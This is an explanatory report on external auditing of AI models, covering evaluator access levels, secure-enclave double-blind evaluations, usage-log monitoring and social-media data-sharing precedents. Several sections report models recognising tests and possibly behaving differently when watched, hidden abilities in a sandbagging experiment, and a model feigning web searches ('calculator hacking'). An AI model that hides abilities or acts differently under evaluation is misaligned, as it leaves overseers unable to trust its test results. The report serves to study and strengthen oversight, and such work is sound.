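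Developers have resisted giving auditors white-box access. While lobbying the EU in 2021, Google claimed that methods such as input/output auditing would always be better than direct access to source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues quote and call unsubstantiated. Auditors will still need to query models, because nobody can read a model's behaviour directly from its weights. But white-box auditors can run every query that black-box auditors can, so this isn't much of an argument for refusing them access. The danger of leaks is a better argument, because stolen weights would be very valuable and a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any procedure they like on the model through an interface that prevents them from copying it.

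In March 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* still described most outside assessments as black-box. The term has since broadened. Charnock and colleagues now count access to several training checkpoints, helpful-only versions and the model's raw reasoning text as black-box. All of these would have been generous by the standards Casper and colleagues criticised.

### What each level of access allows

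Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels and match them to three standards mentioned in the Code.

Access Level 1, their reading of "best practice", gives evaluators the broad form of black-box access and basic information about training, safeguards and internal results. Evaluators get at least 20 business days, which the Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. At this level, evaluators can report obvious vulnerabilities and provide basic assurance, which may be enough for a minor update.

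Access Level 2, "the state of the art", adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data and a partial view of the model's internals. Fine-tuning matters because prompts alone did not reliably recover the hidden abilities in the sandbagging experiment. The evaluator also sees log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. By multiplying the probabilities of a reply's successive pieces, the evaluator can calculate the chance of a particular harmful reply, even if it is one in a million, without sampling millions of replies. This partly avoids the limit set by the rule of three, but the evaluator still has to guess the wording, and a harmful reply can take many forms. With this access, an evaluator can make more reliable claims about what a model can do and how well its safeguards resist attack.

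Access Level 3, described as "more innovative", adds full white-box access, complete internal test reports and an evaluation period of more than 20 business days. It gives an evaluator the best chance of ruling out a hidden ability in the model. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Trask and colleagues say that some evaluators get direct access to weights for high-stakes tests, but that these tend to be people with very close ties to the developer, such as employees.

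The match with the Code is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, and they warn that a company could follow "best practice" and still not comply. They expect the levels to change as companies' practices do.

These levels describe how much of a model an evaluator can see, while the four audit levels of Brundage and colleagues, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), cover a whole company. A high level of access does not guarantee a high AAL, because an evaluator with white-box access to one model might never hear of a more dangerous model that the company uses internally.

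| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What could still be wrong | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions and some internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Staff may not follow the documents; other systems may exist | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; some model internals, sampled logs, staff interviews | The company ran the tests it reported and followed its release rule | Problems outside the samples; sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
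| AAL-3 | Several years; all models and continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | The company complied, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

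At AAL-2, auditors reproduce a sample of the company's internal evaluations, so they can catch a company that reported only its favourable runs. They also compare the audited model with the deployed one. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They note "very high uncertainty" about the costs.

### When a model recognises the test

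Every test described so far relies on a model behaving much as it would in real use. A model that recognizes it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave differently. This could make the results less reliable for both the developer and outside evaluators.

The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often a model mentions being tested. In 2025, Apollo Research saw this in up to a third of its runs testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced such awareness in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. Also in 2026, Anthropic found the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 significantly higher than for earlier models. These figures come from different tests, so they don't form a trend.

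They also miss any model that recognises a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for this in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural suite. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, excerpted in *claude fable 5*, likewise reports significant rates of awareness, which was "not always verbalized".

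Another approach is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts and nine leading models. The usual score is the AUROC, which here is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks. Li and colleagues, who included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, tested 12 newer models on 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

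The method has its own pitfalls. Some models write in a style that others find more natural, and which model wrote a real transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. When six models judged real coding sessions, about half of their answers wrongly classed the sessions as tests. A model that can spot a test when asked may also not consider the possibility otherwise, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models recognise spontaneously, assuming the models answered honestly.

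Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the mixed evidence. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. In other experiments, the size and direction of the effect varied between models. A model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation matters, so evaluators can't assume that the true risk is a bit higher than the measured risk.

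Training can make the problem worse. When OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, covert behaviour fell, but the models also became more aware of their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* points out that some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said that it was being tested. Under the rule of three, 3,000 clean trials therefore limit the failure rate only in situations that the model may recognise as tests, and the rate elsewhere could be higher.

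Developers have two advantages in dealing with test-aware behaviour. They can examine or alter a model's activations, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions work by Hua and colleagues that reduced the behaviour this way. They also have real conversations to build tests from. Researchers at OpenAI proposed taking one, removing the last answer and having the new model write a replacement, so that most of the test is genuine. When Li and colleagues tried this with public data, the original model's style still affected the judgements, even after they replaced the last nine messages. The approach is still promising, but outsiders need access to the developer's traffic to use it properly.

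### Hiding the questions from the developer

If outsiders write new questions and send them through the developer's interface, the developer receives a copy, which could end up in training data even by accident. If they instead ask for the model's weights to run the test themselves, the developer will probably refuse. Trask and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

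In August 2026, Google and AVERI, a nonprofit led by Brundage that works on AI auditing, tried a way around this. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model, on questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. Google supplied the model's weights, and AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and graded them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI never saw the weights, and Google saw neither the questions nor the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran a second evaluation with its own questions.

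Both sides sent their material to a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose processor encrypts everything in memory, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. Before sending anything, each party used hardware attestation to check what software the enclave was running. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from it. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip signs the list of hashes, and each party compares them with the hashes of the software it expects. Each party also includes a new random number in its request so that nobody can pass off an old signed list as new.

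Google's own code for running the model was still a problem because it contains trade secrets, and an enclave would run code that copied AVERI's questions and sent them to Google. The design therefore allows a party to hide parts of its code, provided that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out, so that an evaluator could trust the code without reading it. Once both parties had approved the code, the enclave would run the test and release the results to the recipients they had chosen in advance.

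The pilot fell short of this design, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source functions was too much work, so nobody outside Google could fully inspect the code or restrict it to the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Google publishes the source code and expected hashes of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't reproduce the hashes by rebuilding it because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

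AVERI had to trust Google at several points. An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude. The cloud provider is usually a third party, but here it was Google, the company under test. Moving the enclave to another company's cloud would help, but Google would then have to trust a competitor's data centre with its model weights.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that contracts and promises not to keep logs have long protected outside evaluators' questions at Google. The enclave adds strong protection against accidents, because the questions never enter Google's ordinary logs. It adds less against a company determined to cheat, which could hide something in the code that nobody else inspected. Secure hardware has also had flaws. Trail of Bits' *2025 Year in Review*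 says that in October 2025 the firm disclosed weaknesses in the disk encryption of some confidential computing systems. An attacker with access to the storage disks, which a cloud provider has, could use them to extract data. These flaws may not have affected the pilot, but they show that an enclave's guarantees depend on a lot of software being correct.

Even with perfect attestation, the procedure would not have shown that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google serves to customers. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a prototype meant to close this gap by letting users verify that they are interacting with a model that passed its audit. An enclave also does not prevent evaluation awareness, because the model has to read the questions. AVERI worked only with the model's answers, so this was a black-box test in Casper and colleagues' terms. In principle,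 though, an evaluator could use an enclave to run deeper tests without taking the weights away.

The encryption adds less than 5% overhead, by NVIDIA's measurements. Trask and colleagues found that most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. The pilot used a single graphics processor, and the largest models would need many connected ones. It was still a big advance on the 2024 trial by Anthropic and the British institute, because that trial used the obsolete model GPT-2 and five rows of public data. A government could also hide the questions without an enclave by running the tests itself. The US standards agency NIST is starting a voluntary programme of this kind, initially for image analysis, but a developer would presumably have to trust the agency with its model.

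AVERI took no payment for the work. It gave Google a confidential report, and MINT Research notes that no safety score for Gemini became public.

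## Usage logs and monitoring records

An auditor's test questions only show how a model responds to a test, even when the auditor keeps them secret from the developer. Customers use models in far more ways than an auditor could think of, and the developer's logs are the main evidence of what happens when they do. But the labels in those logs are often wrong, and checking them means reading private conversations.

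### What happens to a record

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant to translate a sexually explicit story, and the company's rules forbid such translations. The company's servers store the request, the reply, the account and the time. If the assistant is an agent, the log may also include each command it ran, the command's result, and the model's written reasoning.

Nobody could read all the usage logs. People send AI providers millions of messages a day, according to *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which describes how Anthropic studies conversations with its assistant Claude. A company can run cheap automated classifiers on most of its traffic and save slower analysis for a sample. OpenAI checks more than a sample of its agents' activity. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes an internal system that reviews tens of millions of agent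 interactions, and OpenAI now also monitors every customer task in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools.

A classifier typically gives each record a category and a score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. A serious alert may then go to a person. OpenAI's internal system pages staff who can stop the agent's work. At Anthropic, a few authorised employees can read flagged conversations in a secure environment.

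The request to translate the story might never be flagged. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often missed translations of explicit material and flagged only 31% of the conversations in one group of unconstrained roleplay. The classifiers also wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat statistics. This 2024 study used another Claude model's ratings as the correct answers, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been that model's.

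The company eventually deletes the conversation, after 30 days in the cases described earlier. If it keeps flagged conversations longer, an auditor who arrives after that could still check whether the alerts were justified, but not what the classifiers missed.

### Missing records

Developers don't have complete records of how their models are used. A business customer may have a zero-retention contract, under which the developer doesn't keep the customer's conversations. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no log at all.

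AI developers hold other records that they can't freely use or share. Anthropic's published research with Clio leaves out all business customers. Anthropic's safety investigations cover some traffic from software developers who connect to Claude directly, but exclude certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. When OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations to predict how new models would behave, it included only users who let it use their data to improve its models. It also removed temporary chats, chats from employees and enterprise customers, and conversations with attached files.

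These gaps mostly affect companies and programmers, who are also likely to give agents access to valuable systems. A low rate of misbehaviour in consumer chats is therefore weak evidence of how an agent behaves in a bank's network. An auditor should ask the developer to list every category of traffic it excluded and the volume of each. Facebook once gave researchers a dataset that turned out to have left out many of its users.

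### Seeing what nobody thought to test

Despite their gaps, logs can reveal problems that no one has written a test for. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of these conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so a test that graded them one at a time would have passed every one. Together they suggested a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic investigated and removed.

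Logs can also reveal new model behavior. GPT-5.1 sometimes opened its web browser, used it as a calculator, and behaved as though it had done a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking". A tester would have had little reason to look for such strange behavior in advance.

Logs contain what a user typed, which may not reveal what the user wanted. If someone asks for a list of a politician's public appearances, the log will look the same whether they are a journalist or a stalker. Logs also don't show what the user does after the conversation ends.

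### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Logs normally show problems only after release. To find them earlier, a developer can replay old conversations and have the new model rewrite the last answer, a method OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025. OpenAI tried this before it released GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates from the replays that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs, before any other safeguard is applied.

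In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of such forecasts. Before each release, they had the new model reply to a random sample of messages from recent ChatGPT conversations. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies was the forecast. After the release, they graded real traffic in the same way and compared the results. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

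The forecasts were fairly accurate, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A true rate of 10 in 100,000 would therefore typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types of forbidden content that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the replays were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests. The older tests also used real prompts, but only difficult ones that had caused trouble before.

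However, a much simpler forecast did about as well overall. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also tried assuming that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The replays were more accurate than this assumption in only 11 of 20 categories, and their average score was no better. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, which are the ones a regulator would care about, but nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

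In the largest error, the replays predicted that GPT-5.4 would use the calculator trick 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were now the same as in real use, any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. These simulation differences explained most of the largest errors, and without them the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI suspects the main cause was that the replays ran on different software from the live product, and says it has since fixed this.

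These are OpenAI's results about its own products. The company fixed its GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, which is good practice, but made them with a version of the method it had updated after the model's release. An outside auditor could improve on this by obtaining a sealed copy of the forecasts before launch.

### Do replays fool the model?

Replays greatly reduced evaluation awareness in ordinary chats. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or real use, it classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays as tests. For conventional tests, which often contained easy clues such as exam-style questions, the figure was at least 98.9%. GPT-5.2 also voiced the thought that someone was testing its alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in conventional alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

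Agents are harder to fool because their work depends on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. When that model had only basic information, a judge shown a real and a simulated run side by side mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model the original run, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell the runs apart.

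On two measures, OpenAI's simulation of Astra on internal Codex tasks was easier to recognise than the best version in the earlier study. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. The last figure isn't a clean comparison because that traffic came from several models. OpenAI gives more weight to its side-by-side test, in which the judge chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time.

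Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. If OpenAI counts only the tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, the reduction at level 3 is about 57%. So the improvement doesn't seem to depend on the tasks where Astra mentioned a test, although it could still depend on tasks where Astra noticed one without mentioning it.

Another developer has started to use real traffic as a baseline for safety tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam voices awareness in safety tests and in deployment. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), where Beam sometimes pointed out what the user was trying to do.

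Replays can't replace deliberate attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and old conversations may not include the riskier tasks that people will give a more capable model. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could replay more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then correct the estimate for their overrepresentation.

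### An outsider without the logs

Auditors can copy part of this method without the developer's help. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with OpenAI's newer models. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. Replaying the public conversations also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%.

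That is surprisingly good for old data in which many conversations are very short, some just a single greeting. But *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools. Public data may be good enough for auditing a chatbot's conversations, but it is a poor substitute for agent logs.

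An overseer can partly fill this gap with its own records. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute used its own staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check whether its tests were realistic. The institute needed no one else's permission to use these records, but its staff are not typical customers.

### Why a count of flags can mislead

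A classifier usually counts the harmful conversations, whether the data are real or replayed. As in A/B tests, its false alarms can outnumber the real cases. An auditor can correct the count using the classifier's sensitivity (the share of harmful conversations it flags) and specificity (the share of harmless ones it does not flag).

Let p be the true share of harmful conversations and f the share that the classifier flags. The flags consist of harmful conversations it caught and harmless ones it flagged by mistake:

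f = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (f + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the classifier flags 0.15% of conversations, with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. Then p, the share of conversations that are harmful, is (0.0015 + 0.999 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.0005/0.899, which is about 0.056%. In a million conversations, there would be 1,500 flags and about 556 harmful conversations. The classifier would catch about 500 of those and miss about 56. The other 1,000 or so flags would be false alarms, so only about a third of all flags would be correct.

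Small changes in the specificity greatly change the estimated true rate. If the specificity were 99.95% instead of 99.9%, the true rate would double to 0.11%. If it were 99.85%, the true rate would be zero and every flag would be wrong. An auditor who receives only the number of flags can't tell which case applies, and neither can a company that hasn't measured its classifier's errors.

Reviewers must read many conversations to measure specificity this precisely. Suppose they check 10,000 harmless conversations and find ten that the classifier wrongly flagged. The estimated specificity is 99.9%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 99.82% to 99.95%. With 0.15% of conversations flagged, the true rate of harmful conversations could be anything from zero to 0.11%.

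Checking the flags directly is more efficient. By reading a random 300 of the 1,500 flagged conversations, reviewers could estimate the share flagged correctly to within about five percentage points, without knowing the specificity. Missed cases are much harder to find because there are only 56 among the 998,500 unflagged conversations, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain at most one. Reviewers can improve their chances by reading more of the conversations that the classifier nearly flagged, as long as they weight the results to account for the uneven sampling.

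Comparisons between two models are more reliable than absolute rates if the classifier is equally accurate for both. Even then, false alarms can make the percentage difference look smaller than it is. For example, if 20 of the serious flags for each of Astra and Sol were wrong, the real numbers would be 14 and 53, and Astra's would be 74% lower than Sol's instead of 53% lower.

Error rates can also change while the model stays the same. For example, a classifier that wrongly flags CVs will raise more false alarms when many people are looking for work. An auditor therefore needs recent error rates, measured on the same kind of traffic as the alarm count.

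### Summaries instead of conversations

A developer can let outsiders learn from its logs without giving them the text, as Clio does by using summaries. One model describes each conversation briefly and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar descriptions and discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. Another model gives each remaining group a title and a short summary, and a final check removes any summary that still contains private information.

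Clio is cheap, at about $49 per 100,000 conversations in 2024, and reasonably accurate. It sorted nearly 20,000 artificial conversations into broad topics with 94% accuracy. Tamkin and colleagues also audited its output for 5,000 real conversations and found no group that contained private information.

The main drawback of these privacy protections is that they hide rare events. If one person got help with a biological weapon, Clio would discard the conversation because no other accounts had similar ones. Anthropic's safety staff avoid this problem by turning off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and they can trace results back to accounts. An outside auditor who received only the privacy-preserving version would have a weaker tool than the company's own staff.

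The privacy protection isn't guaranteed either. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that contained artificial medical conversations mixed with real public conversations. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract their medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the extracted history was almost always correct. The success rate fell in larger datasets. The researchers reported the weakness to Anthropic, which said it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on who can use Clio.

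Limiting access is a sensible response, but it conflicts with using Clio for outside oversight. In August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot that let external researchers study Claude's usage through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic hired outside testers, who couldn't identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers did not consider a malicious researcher or someone close to one. Their attack suggests that an auditor's summaries need protection too, though it used invented patients and a copy of the system, so it doesn't prove that anyone's real records have leaked.

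### Secure rooms and added noise

A developer could also let an auditor analyse its logs in a secure room, as statistical agencies have long done for approved researchers using confidential records. The auditor would write a program, run it on the full records there, and take out only results that someone had checked for private details. This would let the auditor search for a single dangerous conversation or apply their own classifier, which a summary would not allow.

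Less detail is lost if the auditor may read the text of conversations. Without reading any, they can count conversations that match a pattern but can't tell whether the pattern makes sense. If they may read a sample, they can measure error rates properly, but they may have to leave the most persuasive examples out of a public report. In either case, the developer would still control which records the auditor can access.

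Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee by adding random noise to published results. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's records. A method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about whether a particular person is in the data. With ε = 0.1, including one person raises the probability of any result by at most about 11%.

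When each person can add at most one to a count, the usual method at this setting changes the count by no more than about 30 in either direction 95% of the time. A count of 1,500 flags would barely change, but a count of 34, like Astra's serious flags, could come out as anything from 4 to 64. Each further question about the same people requires more noise or weakens the privacy guarantee. Differential privacy therefore works best for common behaviours, while safety auditors are often most interested in rare ones.

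It is also hard to apply to written descriptions, which is why Tamkin and colleagues didn't use it in Clio. Annamalai and colleagues argue that filters alone will never be enough, and mention a system called URANIA that offers formal guarantees for insights from chat data.

### The case against looking

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes. A user who has accepted that the company may analyse these conversations may not have agreed to let a regulator read them. A government might also want them for reasons unrelated to AI safety, such as finding dissidents. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that tools like Clio could threaten civil liberties, and they designed it so that it can't analyse conversations by location. Even if access were well protected, knowing about it might discourage some people from asking a chatbot for help.

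This objection is strong against giving an overseer a copy of the logs, but much weaker against giving it only counts. However, the counts mean little without error rates, and to measure those, someone has to read ordinary people's conversations. Most of these conversations will be innocent, because finding the cases that the classifiers missed requires reading conversations that none of them flagged.

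As a compromise, the auditor could choose a random sample of the logs, and the developer's authorised reviewers could label it after software has removed names and other identifying details. The auditor could then recheck a few hundred of the labels in a secure room. This would expose far fewer people than handing over the logs and make it harder for the company to choose a flattering sample. Using volunteers could reduce the intrusion further, but people who agree to publish their conversations probably have less to hide, so a classifier's error rates might differ for them.

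## What happened when social media companies opened their data

An AI developer that lets outsiders study its logs and tests will face problems that social media companies have already had. Those companies also hold private records of what people say and do, run thousands of A/B tests, and know far more about their products than anyone outside. Since 2018, researchers have studied such records under three main arrangements. In Social Science One, Facebook gave academics a protected dataset. In the 2020 US election studies, academics designed experiments that Facebook (now Meta) carried out. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers apply to a regulator, which can require the company to give them data.

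| Arrangement | Who chose the question | Who ran the analysis | Who could check it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Science One | Academics, within the dataset Facebook built | Academics, on data with added noise | Other approved academics, without the raw records | Facebook left out about half of its US users |
| 2020 election studies | Academics, within limits set by Meta | Both together, but only Meta's staff handled the raw data | An official observer and, later, users of de-identified data | Meta changed the feed during the experiment |
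| Article 40 | Researchers, within the risks named in the Act | Researchers | Regulators and other researchers who obtain access | Some companies obstructed access even to public data |

### The dataset that Facebook built

Gary King, a political scientist, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor, came up with Social Science One when Facebook needed to regain trust. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Under the professors' plan, their organisation would decide which academics received data, and Facebook would have no say over what those academics published. Facebook kept only a limited review to make sure nobody accidentally released confidential information or data about its users (Facebook, 2020).

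King and Persily expected to have the data in about two months, but it took twenty. They spent most of that time negotiating with Facebook over privacy law, getting different parts of the company to agree, and waiting for it to build systems that could share data safely. Facebook sometimes argued that EU privacy law and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission prevented researchers from analysing individual records, even with the names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but they acknowledged that Facebook had just paid a $5 billion fine and that it, not they, would have to pay any further one. The project's donors had mixed feelings about the delay. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Facebook Gives Researchers Too Little Data to Complete Project, Donor Says* reports that one donor, Arnold, was not convinced that Facebook had acted in bad faith but found it hard to look back without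 some cynicism.

The dataset that Facebook finally released in early 2020 was a table of 38 million web links that people had publicly shared more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019. The company processed roughly an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of raw data to make it. The table showed how many people had viewed, clicked on, liked or shared each link, and whether fact-checkers had assessed it. Messing, who led the Facebook team, explains in *Facebook Condor URLs Data Release* (2020) that the table broke these counts down by month, country, age and gender, among other things. No internet company had previously given academics data on what people saw, as opposed to what they posted.

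Facebook protected the counts with differential privacy, which adds random noise, as described earlier. According to Facebook's *URL Shares FAQ*, the guarantee applied mainly to single actions, so nobody could work out from the table whether a particular person had clicked on a particular link. It only partly protected a person's whole history.

The noise made the data harder to use correctly. Suppose a researcher wants to know how strongly views of a link predict shares of it, and draws the best-fitting line through the data. If the view counts contain random noise, the slope of that line will on average be too shallow:

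estimated slope = true slope × V/(V + N)

Here V is the variance of the true view counts and N is the variance of the noise. If N is a quarter of V, the estimated slope is only 80% of the true one. When several variables are noisy, the estimate can also exaggerate an effect or reverse its sign. But anyone who knows how much noise there is can correct for it. *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* (Evans and King, 2022) presents an efficient way to do this for a table of this size. The corrected estimates are less precise, as if the researcher had a large sample of the data instead of all of it. King and Persily accepted that some valid questions, particularly about small groups, would become impossible to answer.

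### Half the users were missing

For about two years academics used this table to study misinformation. In 2021, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found that it did not match figures Facebook had published about its most popular posts. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that the US data covered only about half of Facebook's US users. Facebook had left out everyone whose political leaning it could not detect from their activity.

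Researchers told reporters they had lost months of work, and some feared for their students' doctorates (Smith, 2021, *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*). At least one suspected sabotage. Facebook apologised by email. It apologised again in a conference call with 47 people, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021). Persily, who had by then left the project's leadership, called the error a "fundamental breach of promises" in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. He also said that governments should force companies to share data securely.

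Sabotage seems unlikely, because the error made Facebook look worse. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in an addendum to an earlier research note. Fake news made up an estimated 10% of clicks on links in December 2018 in the faulty table and 7% in the corrected one, because the users missing from the faulty table clicked on less fake news.

A second comparison is more worrying for anyone who plans to rely on a company's data. In a separate, representative sample of Facebook users, fake news made up only 2.5% of clicks. Most of the gap between 10% and 2.5% therefore remained after Facebook had corrected its mistake. This remaining gap came from the rule that a link needed 100 public shares to be in the table, because people are more likely to share fake news publicly than other links they view. Facebook had disclosed that rule, but it distorted this estimate more than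 the undocumented omission of half the country's users did. Researchers could measure the distortion only because they had data from another source.

Many experts failed to notice the missing users because the table counted actions instead of people, so they could not add up the users and compare the total with Facebook's known audience. A company could prevent this problem by stating how many accounts each table covers and how many it excluded, which would reveal nothing about any individual. An auditor of an AI developer's logs would still want a second source, as Giglietto had, because the developer could get those counts wrong too.

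### Experiments on the live feed

Click data can show what people saw, but not whether seeing it changed them. In spring 2020, Meta and a group of academics already connected with Social Science One began planning experiments for the coming election. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academics, most of whom studied American politics, and the group planned 17 papers with Meta's researchers.

The best-known experiment tested the algorithm that ranks posts in a user's feed. Critics had long blamed these algorithms for making Americans more hostile to each other, and some wanted platforms to show the newest posts first. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned some users to a newest-first feed while the others kept the normal ranking. Princeton's public affairs school reports that about 23,000 Facebook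 users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and the researchers combined records of users' activity on the platforms with surveys of their opinions.

CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that participants with the normal ranking spent 73% more time per day on the platforms than the average monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore cut time on the platforms by about a fifth (1.37/1.73 is 0.79). The participants were also unusually keen users to begin with, since even those with the chronological feed spent more time than average.

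On both platforms, the chronological feed showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, it also showed them less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. Yet after three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in how far apart people's views were on political issues, how much they disliked the other side, or how much they knew about politics.

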